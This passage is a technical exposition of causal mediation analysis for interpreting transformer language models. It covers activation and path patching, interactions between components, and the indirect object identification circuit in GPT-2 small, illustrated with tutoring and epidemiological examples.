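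Some researchers use replacement values other than those from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues list options such as zero, an average over many inputs, or the original activation plus random noise, and warn that these are different operations that pick out different components. Setting a head's output to zero resembles fixing every pupil's practice at zero hours instead of the hours she would have practised without a tutor, so it gives neither of the two indirect effects.

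### Path patching

Activation patching changes what every later component receives from the patched one, whereas path patching changes what only one later component receives. This lets the researcher measure the effect along a chosen edge of the graph. In the terminology of Geiger and colleagues, activation patching is an interchange intervention, which fixes a variable at the value it would have under a different input. Path patching is a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted value comes from a run that already contained an intervention.

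Suppose we want the effect of an early head S that goes straight into a later head R. In the denoising direction, the steps are:

1. Run both prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Run the corrupted prompt with S's clean output, hold every other component before R at its corrupted output, and store what R now computes.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with R's output set to the value from step 2, and let the later components recompute.

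Because the stream is a sum, step 2 amounts to subtracting S's corrupted output from R's input and adding S's clean output. In step 3, S has its corrupted output again, so its clean output affects the prediction only through R. The effect along that route is the result of step 3 minus the ordinary corrupted prediction.

The corresponding intervention on pupils, which no school can carry out, would make them confident while they practise but not while they sit the exam. In a network, the intervention takes one or two more runs. The main obstacle is the number of edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 heads to patch but 9,504 edges from one head to a head in a later layer.

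### Which assumptions carry over

If researchers couldn't intervene on a network, recordings of its activations would be less useful than survey data. The second step of the front-door method compares pupils who have the same amount of tutoring but practise different amounts. Recordings allow no such comparison for a head's output, because a network computes the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt. Recording more prompts doesn't help, because each new prompt changes the bypass as well as the head's output.

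Patching supplies the missing variation. The researcher chooses the prompt, so nothing confounds the difference between the two runs. She also sets the head's output, which removes every causal arrow into the head, including those from earlier components.

The same regularity removes the need for a cross-world assumption. A prompt gives the same result however often we run it, so the researcher can store the head's output on the clean prompt and insert it into the corrupted run. As Vig and colleagues put it, the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can observe the same unit under two treatments, doesn't arise for a trained model. (If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can use their probabilities as the outcome.)

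| Assumption | In the tutoring study | In activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding of cause and outcome | Necessary for the natural indirect effect, but not for the population intervention version | Holds, because the researcher sets the prompt |
| No hidden confounding of mediator and outcome | Necessary | Holds, because the patch overrides the component's inputs |
| No influence of unmeasured pathways on the mediator | Necessary | Usually false, but causes no bias |
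| Cross-world independence | Necessary in general | Unnecessary, because the researcher can compute Y(0, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)) |
| Exhaustiveness | Necessary only for the total effect | False for a single head or MLP, but the researcher can measure the total effect separately |
| Additivity in the outcome | Necessary for a single pathway effect that holds whatever state the other pathways are in | Still necessary |

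In the example with Anna and Ben, 1.0 and 1.5 are both exact, but each depends on what the bypass carries at the time, so neither measures the head's contribution independently of the rest of the network. We can speak of "the contribution of this head" without naming a bypass only if the two numbers are equal. More prompts would make the averages more precise but would not make them equal.

Even if the patching results agree, they describe only the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt had repeated Anna's name instead of Ben's, a head that only detects whether a name repeats would produce the same output in both runs. Patching it would change nothing, although the model might need it to answer either prompt. Patching can also put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, which is another reason to distrust some patches.

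### What the recanting witness shows here

Vaidvanathan and colleagues motivate their analysis with the recanting witness, a variable that lies on both a route we want to count and a route we want to exclude. In a network with a residual stream, every component has such a variable upstream, because earlier outputs both feed into the component and bypass it. They see this as a principled reason to suspect that patching fails to isolate a component's effect.

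They prove that denoising equals the path-specific effect through the component with all the bypass edges blocked, so the problem isn't identification. This effect is the network's version of "everything through practice", which was not identifiable for pupils. In a network, the activations from both prompts are available, so one patched run is enough.

A recanting witness also doesn't by itself make noising and denoising disagree. In the linear tutoring equations with an arrow from confidence to practice, confidence is a recanting witness, but the pure and total indirect effects are both 1.48. The version without that arrow, but with the product of practice and confidence in the equation for the mark, has no recanting witness, yet the two effects are 1.0 and 1.2. Whether noising and denoising agree depends on how later layers combine the component's output with the bypass. If the prediction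 were a function of one plus a function of the other, they would agree no matter how many earlier components fed into both.

The residual stream makes disagreement more likely, because changing the prompt usually changes the bypass along with the component. An interaction requires both to change, but it also requires later layers to combine them non-additively. We can't tell from the shape of the graph whether they do.

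### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues addressed this question in 2020 with five versions of GPT-2, ranging from 82 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. In one experiment, they patched neurons, the individual numbers in the model's vectors. One baseline prompt was "The nurse said that", and the treated prompt replaced "nurse" with "man". The outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which rose from 0.14 with the baseline prompt to 13.1 with the treated prompt. They expressed each effect as the change in this ratio divided by its baseline value, so the total effect here was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

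For attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer, and "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse. The treatment changed "she" to "he". They patched each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each word, rather than the head's output. The content drawn from those words still came from the baseline prompt, so their mediator is narrower than the one in the four runs above.

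In both experiments, the baseline prompt supplied the bypass and the treated prompt supplied the mediator, so the indirect effects are pure. The effects were concentrated in a small share of the components. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads together had as much effect as patching all 144, and patching 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. The main results for heads exclude sentences with a negative or small total effect, which were 73 of the 160 for GPT-2 small, so the averages describe sentences in which the pronoun clearly mattered.

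Vig and colleagues were surprised that the total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because the model is highly nonlinear. They showed that this follows if the pure and total indirect effects are equal, a condition they identified with the no-interaction assumption in the causal literature. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe this condition as an assumption of the framework, but Vig and colleagues also tested it. They plotted the two indirect effects against each other for all heads and sentences and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects agreed closely on average, but the line leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so some heads may still have interacted substantially with the rest of the model on particular sentences.

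Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of patching components together with the sum of their separate effects. For attention heads, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the joint effect was 112.3 and the sum was 4.0. They concluded that heads work mostly independently, while neurons amplify one another.

Part of this contrast may come from the outcome measure. Suppose each of ten neurons adds 0.45 to the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", so their effects are additive on this scale. Each neuron then multiplies the ratio of probabilities by e^0.45, or about 1.57, which is a separate effect of 0.57. The ten separate effects sum to 5.7, but together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 90, a joint effect of 89. The experiment on heads involved much smaller changes, with an average total effect of 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and for small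 changes multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also attribute the near-additivity of heads to small changes, arguing that swapping one pronoun barely changes either the head or its bypass. They prove that the interaction must be small when both changes are small and the later layers are not too sharply curved. It therefore seems risky to treat the 2020 result as a general property of attention heads.

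### Confounding by the topic of a conversation

Controlling the prompt rules out confounding only for the cause the researcher varies. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that earlier work on harmful outputs overlooked the topic of the conversation. Politics, for example, attracts more toxic language than most topics. A component that responds to political content would be active during many toxic answers even if it contributed nothing to their toxicity. In their causal graph, the topic influences both the question and the toxicity of the answer, just as parental wealth influences both tutoring and marks.

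Fotouhi and colleagues record an ordinary run for each prompt, without patching, and reweight the runs to remove the association between topic and question, much as the weighting estimator in the Zanzibar study reweighted women. They then estimate the average indirect effect through each MLP. They applied this method to two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, on a public set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. After adjusting for topic, they found that the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. They interpret this as evidence that toxicity is less localized than it appears without the adjustment.

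The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They call the experiments preliminary and did not test whether disabling the MLPs they identified would reduce toxicity, leaving that for later work. They divided the prompts into only three topics, whose rates of toxic answers ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini, so topic, as they measured it, did not strongly predict toxicity. Their method also requires that different prompts be able to produce the same activations, which they acknowledge may not hold because the prompt determines the activations. Compressing the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions eases this problem but discards information.

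The arrow from topic to answer must also pass through the prompt, because that is all a language model receives. Topic is therefore not a confounder when the cause being studied is the complete prompt, but it becomes one when the researcher replaces the prompt with a summary that omits part of the topic, or studies one property of the prompt, such as its hostility.

Patching can lead to the same mistake when the prompts are badly matched. Suppose the clean prompt is a hostile question about an election and the corrupted prompt is a friendly one about cooking. The four runs correctly measure what happens when one prompt replaces the other, but the researcher can't tell from them whether a head responds to hostility or to politics. Repeating the experiment on a thousand similar pairs wouldn't help. The researcher would need a hostile and a friendly question about the same election.

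## How strongly components interact in transformers

For any component, denoising gives the pure indirect effect and noising gives the total indirect effect. The difference between the two is the mediated interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived a formula for it and measured it in several language models. In GPT-2 small, the interaction is often as large as the effects themselves.

### Interaction as curvature

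For the later layers, the four patching runs differ only in one vector, the residual stream just after the component has added its output. Let z′ be this vector in the corrupted run. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component's output by Δm and its bypass by Δb. If Ψ is the function that later layers use to turn the vector into the outcome, the four runs compute:

- corrupted: Ψ(z′)
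- denoised: Ψ(z′ + Δm)
- noised: Ψ(z′ + Δb)
- clean: Ψ(z′ + Δm + Δb)

The four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. We can reach any point inside it by making only part of each change, so let g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sΔm + tΔb), with s and t between 0 and 1. The interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure one:

interaction = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)]

Each bracket is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral of the slope ∂g/∂s. The first bracket uses the slope at t = 1 and the second uses the slope at t = 0. The difference between these slopes is in turn the integral over t of ∂²g/∂s∂t. By the chain rule, this second derivative equals ΔmᵀHΔb, where H is the Hessian of Ψ, the table of all its second derivatives. Δm and Δb are constants, so they come out of the integral:

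interaction = Δmᵀ H̄ Δb

Here H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. Each entry of a Hessian measures how much the outcome's slope in one variable changes when another variable changes. In the tutoring example with the mark 2M + 3N + MN, an extra unit of confidence raises the effect of a unit of practice on the mark by 1, so the entry for practice and confidence is 1. Tutoring changes practice by 0.5 and confidence by 0.4, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same mediated interaction as before.

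The interaction can't exceed the length of Δm times the length of Δb times the largest curvature inside the parallelogram. The length of Δm measures how differently the component responds to the two prompts, and the length of Δb measures how differently everything around it responds. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear function. In a transformer, it comes from the attention weights, the MLPs and a normalization step that rescales the stream before each layer, so that a large contribution from one component shrinks the influence of the others. Even large changes produce little interaction if Ψ has little curvature in their directions.

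The interaction is exactly zero if the component doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if Ψ is a sum of one function of the component's change and another of the bypass's change. The derivation requires Ψ to be smooth, which it is when made from the usual building blocks of GPT-2 and Llama. The three conditions don't require smoothness, because they use only Ψ's values at the four corners.

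Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked the formula on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched output in steps from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as it would if the average curvature were about constant. It was positive for some heads and negative for others.

### Networks with no interaction to find

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use compiled transformers to test methods for finding circuits (the sets of components responsible for a behaviour), because they know from the program which components matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a public collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs.

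Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore produces an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with another value that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A circuit-finding method can do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model, where interactions are common.

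In another kind of network, the bypass is missing altogether. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained 75 variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from that list. They changed one group of input features at a time, such as a person's financial data, and measured how far the compressed numbers moved. They then froze one layer of the compressing network at its original values and measured how much of the effect remained:

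mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

Roy and colleagues treated any ratio below 0 or above 1 as a sign that effects don't add. They found no such ratio in any model, and at one point concluded that the networks behaved linearly enough for the decomposition to hold exactly.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the layers form a single chain without skip connections, and freezing any of them blocks the only route from the input. The remaining effect is then zero and the ratio is 1, however curved the layers are. In the formula, Δb is zero. Roy and colleagues give this explanation themselves later in the paper. They call the ratio trivially satisfied and recommend studying networks with several pathways.

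The check would also be unreliable in a network with a bypass. In the example with Anna and Ben, the total effect is 4.0, and 2.5 of it remains when we hold the head at its corrupted output. The ratio is (4.0 − 2.5) / 4.0 = 0.375, which passes the check even though the interaction is 0.5. An additive network can fail the check. If a component lowers the outcome by 1 and its bypass raises it by 3, the total effect is 2 and freezing the component leaves 3, so the ratio is (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5.

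### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers often patch every head in a model and keep those with the largest effects. Noising and denoising lead to the same choice if they rank the heads the same way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
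|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Prompts from Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year change | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Unrelated names replace all names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
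| Indirect object identification | Unrelated names replace all names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year change | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two prompts, since similar prompts keep both Δm and Δb small. The number of changed words is a poor measure of this similarity, because the lengths in the formula are distances between activations, and changing a single token can move activations a long way. For example, one greater-than prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a good model continues with a number above 32. The corrupted version changes only 32 to 01, yet the correlation is about as low as when every name changes.

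The gender-bias result also qualifies Vig and colleagues' finding that the two indirect effects of attention heads were nearly equal. That finding concerns the size of the effects, which a few heads dominate. A rank correlation weights every head equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order may mean little. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether noising and denoising give different results for the few heads with large effects.

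### The indirect object identification circuit

For that, we need a task for which researchers have already worked out what individual heads do. The prompt about Anna and Ben is an example of indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete the sentence with the name that occurs only once. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small. It contains these groups:

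- Three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads work out that a name has occurred before, and where.
- Four S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. (The S stands for the sentence's subject, here Ben.)
- Three name movers copy the other name, Anna, into the prediction.
- Two negative name movers push the prediction towards the wrong name.
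- Eight backup name movers affect the prediction after someone disables the name movers. Only four of them behave like name movers.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling groups of heads together. Most later studies have replaced this laborious method with patching one component at a time, so the circuit is a good test of what the newer method misses.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but uses unrelated names that don't repeat, as in "Dora and Eli were at the station. Frank gave the ticket to". The outcome is the logit of the clean prompt's correct name minus the logit of its repeated name. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The ranks order all 144 heads from most positive to most negative.

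| Head | Group | Pure effect (rank) | Total effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
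| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect. Its clean output brings Anna's name into a run that otherwise contains only Dora, Eli and Frank, which raises Anna's logit relative to Ben's by 2.575. But removing that output from the clean run lowers this difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. For L9H6, the compensation is so strong that removing the head improves the model's answer.

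L8H6 shows the opposite pattern. Its pure effect is close to zero because steering later heads away from Ben's name does nothing in a prompt that mentions neither Ben nor Anna. In the clean run, however, the name movers depend on L8H6, and removing it reduces performance more than removing any other head.

Suppose a researcher builds a 26-head circuit from the top 26 heads in one of the two rankings. L9H9 ranks first under denoising but twelfth under noising, and the four backup heads that resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. The noising circuit leaves out one of those four, L9H0, and one of the three name movers, L9H6. The denoising circuit misses much more. It includes only one of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, L5H5 in nineteenth place, while the noising circuit includes all nine. The denoising circuit also leaves out L8H6.

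Ranking total effects by absolute size would solve part of the problem, because L9H6 would rank ninth. It wouldn't help with L9H0, whose total effect is tiny, or with L8H6 under denoising.

More similar prompts would make the two rankings agree more closely, but if both prompts contain a repeated name, the comparison would miss the heads that detect it. When the two names are swapped, the interaction almost disappears, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. That includes L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

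The averages in the table are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than the average. Even an accurate average may therefore be far from a head's effect on a particular prompt.

### Removing several heads at once

Researchers usually patch heads one at a time and then make claims about a group. This adds another kind of interaction. If removing a head means noising it, and the cost is the resulting fall in the logit difference, then for two heads

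cost of removing A and B = cost of removing A + cost of removing B + cross-interaction of A and B

The effect of removing one head is its total indirect effect, which already includes that head's interaction with its bypass. The cross-interaction between heads is additional, and measurements on single heads can't detect it. Three heads have three cross-interactions between pairs and one that involves all three. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, every group of two or more heads has its own cross-interaction, so a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them.

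The formula also applies to groups of components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it, and measured how much performance dropped when they removed each group alone and both together.

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit removed | 4.75 | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, removing all the heads would cause a drop of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from removing the circuit alone, and the cross-interaction is −2.52. Removing all the heads also caused a smaller drop than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The outside heads improve the model's performance by 1.44 when the circuit is present, but shift its output towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit is removed.

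A common way to evaluate a proposed circuit is to remove everything else and measure how much the behaviour changes. Here it changes by 1.44. The contribution of the heads outside the circuit changes sign when the circuit is missing, so 1.44 should not be read as a fixed contribution from those heads.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured cross-interactions between particular heads. When one head depends on another's output, removing either breaks the chain, so removing both has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the cross-interaction is negative. When one head can take over from another, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one, and the cross-interaction is positive. The mediated interaction has the opposite sign in each case because it is a head's effect with the bypass intact minus its effect with the bypass corrupted, while the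 cross-interaction subtracts in the reverse order.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head had negative cross-interactions. The strongest was −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. This is consistent with the S-inhibition heads using information from the earlier heads.

The backup heads were more surprising. If they substitute for the name movers, they should matter more once all three name movers are gone. This was true of L10H2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and of L11H2, which went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Their mediated interactions are negative, so something in the bypass reduces their effect on the clean prompt, but it isn't the presence of the name movers.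 We can't identify which other components are responsible from the mediated interaction of a single head.

The effect of the negative name movers also depends on which other heads are present. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 without L8H6. Without the name movers, it raises the difference by 0.27.

MLPs interact in similar ways. In the greater-than task, removing MLP 1 from GPT-2 small worsens performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 worsens it by 0.517. Removing both worsens it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each MLP partly compensates when the other is removed. An earlier description of this circuit treated the early MLPs as a chain, except that MLP 2 didn't rely on MLP 1.

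### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes occur together and either alone would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it. Similarly, a search that tests one neuron at a time would miss two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum.

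Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which the second cause has no effect unless the first one fails. For example, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, which has no first cause to start from. In a case of preemption, a researcher who has found the first cause can remove it and look for new effects, as Wang and colleagues did with the backup heads.

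Mueller argues that missing a few redundant components matters even if a search finds most components, because models may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects that parallel causes in networks usually add up, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

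L9H9's output is enough to raise Anna's logit by 2.575, but removing it has little effect. This looks like overdetermination, and it would be if the heads that compensate were already promoting Anna. But because later layers recompute their outputs during noising, those heads could instead have changed what they do when L9H9's output disappeared, which would be closer to preemption.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests a third possibility, that apparent repair is a link between components that is already active in the undamaged model. If a later head always cancels part of what L9H9 writes, removing L9H9 also removes the cancellation, so the loss is smaller than we might expect. In the indirect object identification circuit, the responses of seven heads fit the paper's law for how such responses grow with the size of an intervention, and all seven opposed the altered component. This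 may account for part of the compensation. But cancellation of a fixed strength would reduce the pure and total effects equally. Cancellation could explain why one is 2.575 and the other 0.294 only if it were stronger on the clean prompt.

### Other tests of the circuit and of larger models

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested ten heads of the same circuit but replaced heads with their average outputs instead of their outputs on a corrupted prompt. They tried all 1,024 combinations of active and replaced heads, so they could measure how much each head added in each of the 512 combinations of the other nine.

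L10H0, a name mover, lowered the logit difference by 0.24 when it was the only active head of the ten, but raised it by about 0.78 in its best combination. L9H6's effect ranged from −1.21 to 0.19, depending on which other heads were active. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that L9H6 helps in one setting and harms in another. These ranges come from the most extreme of 512 combinations, so they exaggerate how strongly the heads usually interact. The induction and S-inhibition heads depended on each other more than any other two groups, which agrees with the evidence for a chain.

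L9H9 alone had an effect of −0.05 when Aghilar and colleagues activated it without the other nine heads, compared with 2.575 in the denoising experiment. This is probably because a name mover can't select the right name to copy when the S-inhibition heads are inactive, whereas denoising inserts an output that L9H9 computed while those heads were active. The heads interact in both experiments, but the size of the interactions depends on what replaces the missing heads.

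Aghilar and colleagues also show why measuring every pair may not be enough. Suppose an outcome occurs when an odd number of three switches are on. If the third switch is set at random, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the outcome, so several standard measures of pairwise interaction return zero even though the three switches together determine the outcome.

There is less evidence from other models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared noising with denoising on 71 pairs of prompts about choices over time. For the two most important attention layers, noising had a much larger effect than denoising, so their interactions were positive, like L8H6's.

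Most other studies remove several components at once and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each separately. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) did this for attention heads and MLP neurons in language models trained on medicine. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was 24% below the sum. The differences in the other models were much smaller, and the paper doesn't interpret them because nobody has repeated the measurement. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined the heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. In four models, the damage from removing only the five most important of these heads, plus the damage from removing only the rest, was well over the damage from removing the whole group.

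Both papers attribute the shortfall to overlap between components that do similar work. In GPT-2, however, chains of components produced a shortfall, while components that could replace each other produced an excess. We therefore can't conclude from a shortfall that components are redundant without knowing how they connect.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) measured how attention heads interact in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. For one form of sycophancy, removing the ten most important heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of removing them separately, which is nearly additive. For two other forms, the joint effect was between 1.27 and 1.48 times the sum. The effects of heads can therefore be nearly additive for one behaviour of a model but not for a closely related one.

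*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked how compensation built up in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. The experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more with each removal, while heads that normally suppress copied text did so less and had almost stopped by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't produce the same response, so the backup heads must react at least partly to changes that reach them by other routes.

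Interactions also affect which heads a model can do without. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimated them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using multiple-choice questions on American history. Interactions accounted for a noticeably larger share of the heads' influence in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Using these estimates to choose which heads to delete left the model with more correct answers than using a purely additive method.

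## Checking and reporting a claim about one component

Patching one head gives an exact number, but it applies only to one direction of patching and one set of prompts. A claim about what the head does in the model is usually broader, and researchers have several ways to check it.

### Both effects, their difference and the prompts

The check that takes the least compute is to patch in both directions and report the pure indirect effect, the total indirect effect and the mediated interaction. For the head in the example with Anna and Ben, these are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. A researcher who has already done the denoising run needs only one more run per pair of prompts to get the other two numbers.

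Positive and negative interactions on different prompts can cancel out, so an average interaction near zero doesn't show that the head acts independently of its bypass. The researcher should also report how much the interaction varies across prompts.

She also has to describe the comparison prompts. Comparison prompts that resemble the originals make the interaction small and can hide heads that matter, as happened when Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names. Close agreement is weak evidence if the prompts share the feature that the head responds to. Using two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the names and one that replaces them all, would reveal this problem.

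### Interventional effects with several mediators

When there are several mediators, we may want to divide the total effect among them. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) does this with random draws like those in Robins's proposal. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that such interventional effects shift the distribution of the mediator across people.

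Suppose a lottery assigns tutoring and a researcher has measured both practice and confidence. Let Y(d, m, n) be the mark with tutoring d, practice m and confidence n. M̃(d) is the practice of a randomly chosen pupil under tutoring d, and Ñ(d) is the confidence of another pupil, drawn separately. If background variables matter, the draws come from pupils with the same background. The effects are the averages of:

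- through practice: Y(1, M̃(1), Ñ(0)) − Y(1, M̃(0), Ñ(0))
- through confidence: Y(1, M̃(1), Ñ(1)) − Y(1, M̃(1), Ñ(0))
- direct: Y(1, m, n) − Y(0, m, n), where m and n both come from the same randomly chosen untutored pupil

The remainder is the total effect minus these three. Separate draws break any link between a pupil's practice and her confidence, and the remainder is the part of the effect that arises because tutoring changes this link.

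Estimating these effects requires assuming that there is no unmeasured confounding of tutoring, the mediators and the mark, but it requires no cross-world assumption. Confidence and practice may share a hidden cause, and the researcher doesn't need to know which influences the other. In the linear example with an arrow from confidence to practice, the effect through practice is 1.48 and the effect through confidence is 1.2, for a total of 2.68. The method can't be used unless confidence has been measured.

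Vansteelandt and Daniel applied it to 29,580 women in northern England with breast cancer. Of those living in affluent areas, 95.9% survived for a year after diagnosis, compared with 93.2% of the others. After adjusting for region and year of diagnosis, they divided the difference as follows:

| Part of the effect | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Total | 2.8 |
| Through age and stage of cancer at diagnosis | 0.7 |
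| Through treatment (major surgery or not) | 0.02 |
| Remainder, from the link between stage and treatment | 0.7 |
| Direct | 1.3 |

Among poorer women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery, and this link was weaker among affluent women. Vansteelandt and Daniel interpret the remainder as the survival poorer women would gain if doctors and patients took cancer stage into account as they do for affluent women. They present the analysis mainly as an illustration because it reduces treatment to two categories.

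The remainder can also correct an error in the other terms. Smoking in pregnancy raises the risk of asthma only in children with a certain genotype. If a programme persuaded only the mothers of children without that genotype to stop, the reduction in smoking would prevent no asthma. As with the boarders and day pupils, random draws would still give an effect through smoking, and only the remainder would cancel it.

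Pathways can interact even when the remainder is zero. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, a medical application, describes the remainder as the effect that acts through interactions with and among the mediators, which is easy to misread. In the tutoring example where the mark contains the product of practice and confidence, the two interact, but the remainder is zero because tutoring doesn't change how closely they are linked. The effect of whichever mediator we switch second includes the interaction of 0.2.

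### Concept explanations for neural networks

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, used these ideas to train a network whose outputs people can explain with familiar concepts. For an aircraft that follows another, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". They took an existing network, froze it, and added a new part that turns its last internal layer into one vector per concept. An attention layer computes the action from these vectors alone, so no information bypasses the concepts. Written in the notation used here, their formula for the effect through concept j is the average of

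Y(1, Mⱼ(1), M₋ⱼ(0)) − Y(1, Mⱼ(0), M₋ⱼ(0))

where M₋ⱼ stands for all the other mediators. The total effect is the direct effect plus all these indirect effects plus a remainder. The formula resembles Vansteelandt and Daniel's, but it uses the mediators' own values in place of random draws, and it keeps the other mediators at baseline for every concept. Its remainder therefore contains all the interaction among the mediators, not just the effect of a changed link between them.

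The evaluation handles interaction in yet another way. Rountree and colleagues switch the concepts from one setting to the other in every possible order and average each concept's contribution over the orders. This average is the Shapley value, and it divides interactions among the concepts so that nothing remains. Applied to the tutoring example with the product term, the different methods give:

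| Method | Through practice | Through confidence | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mediator switched alone from baseline | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Vansteelandt and Daniel, practice first | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Vansteelandt and Daniel, confidence first | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0 |

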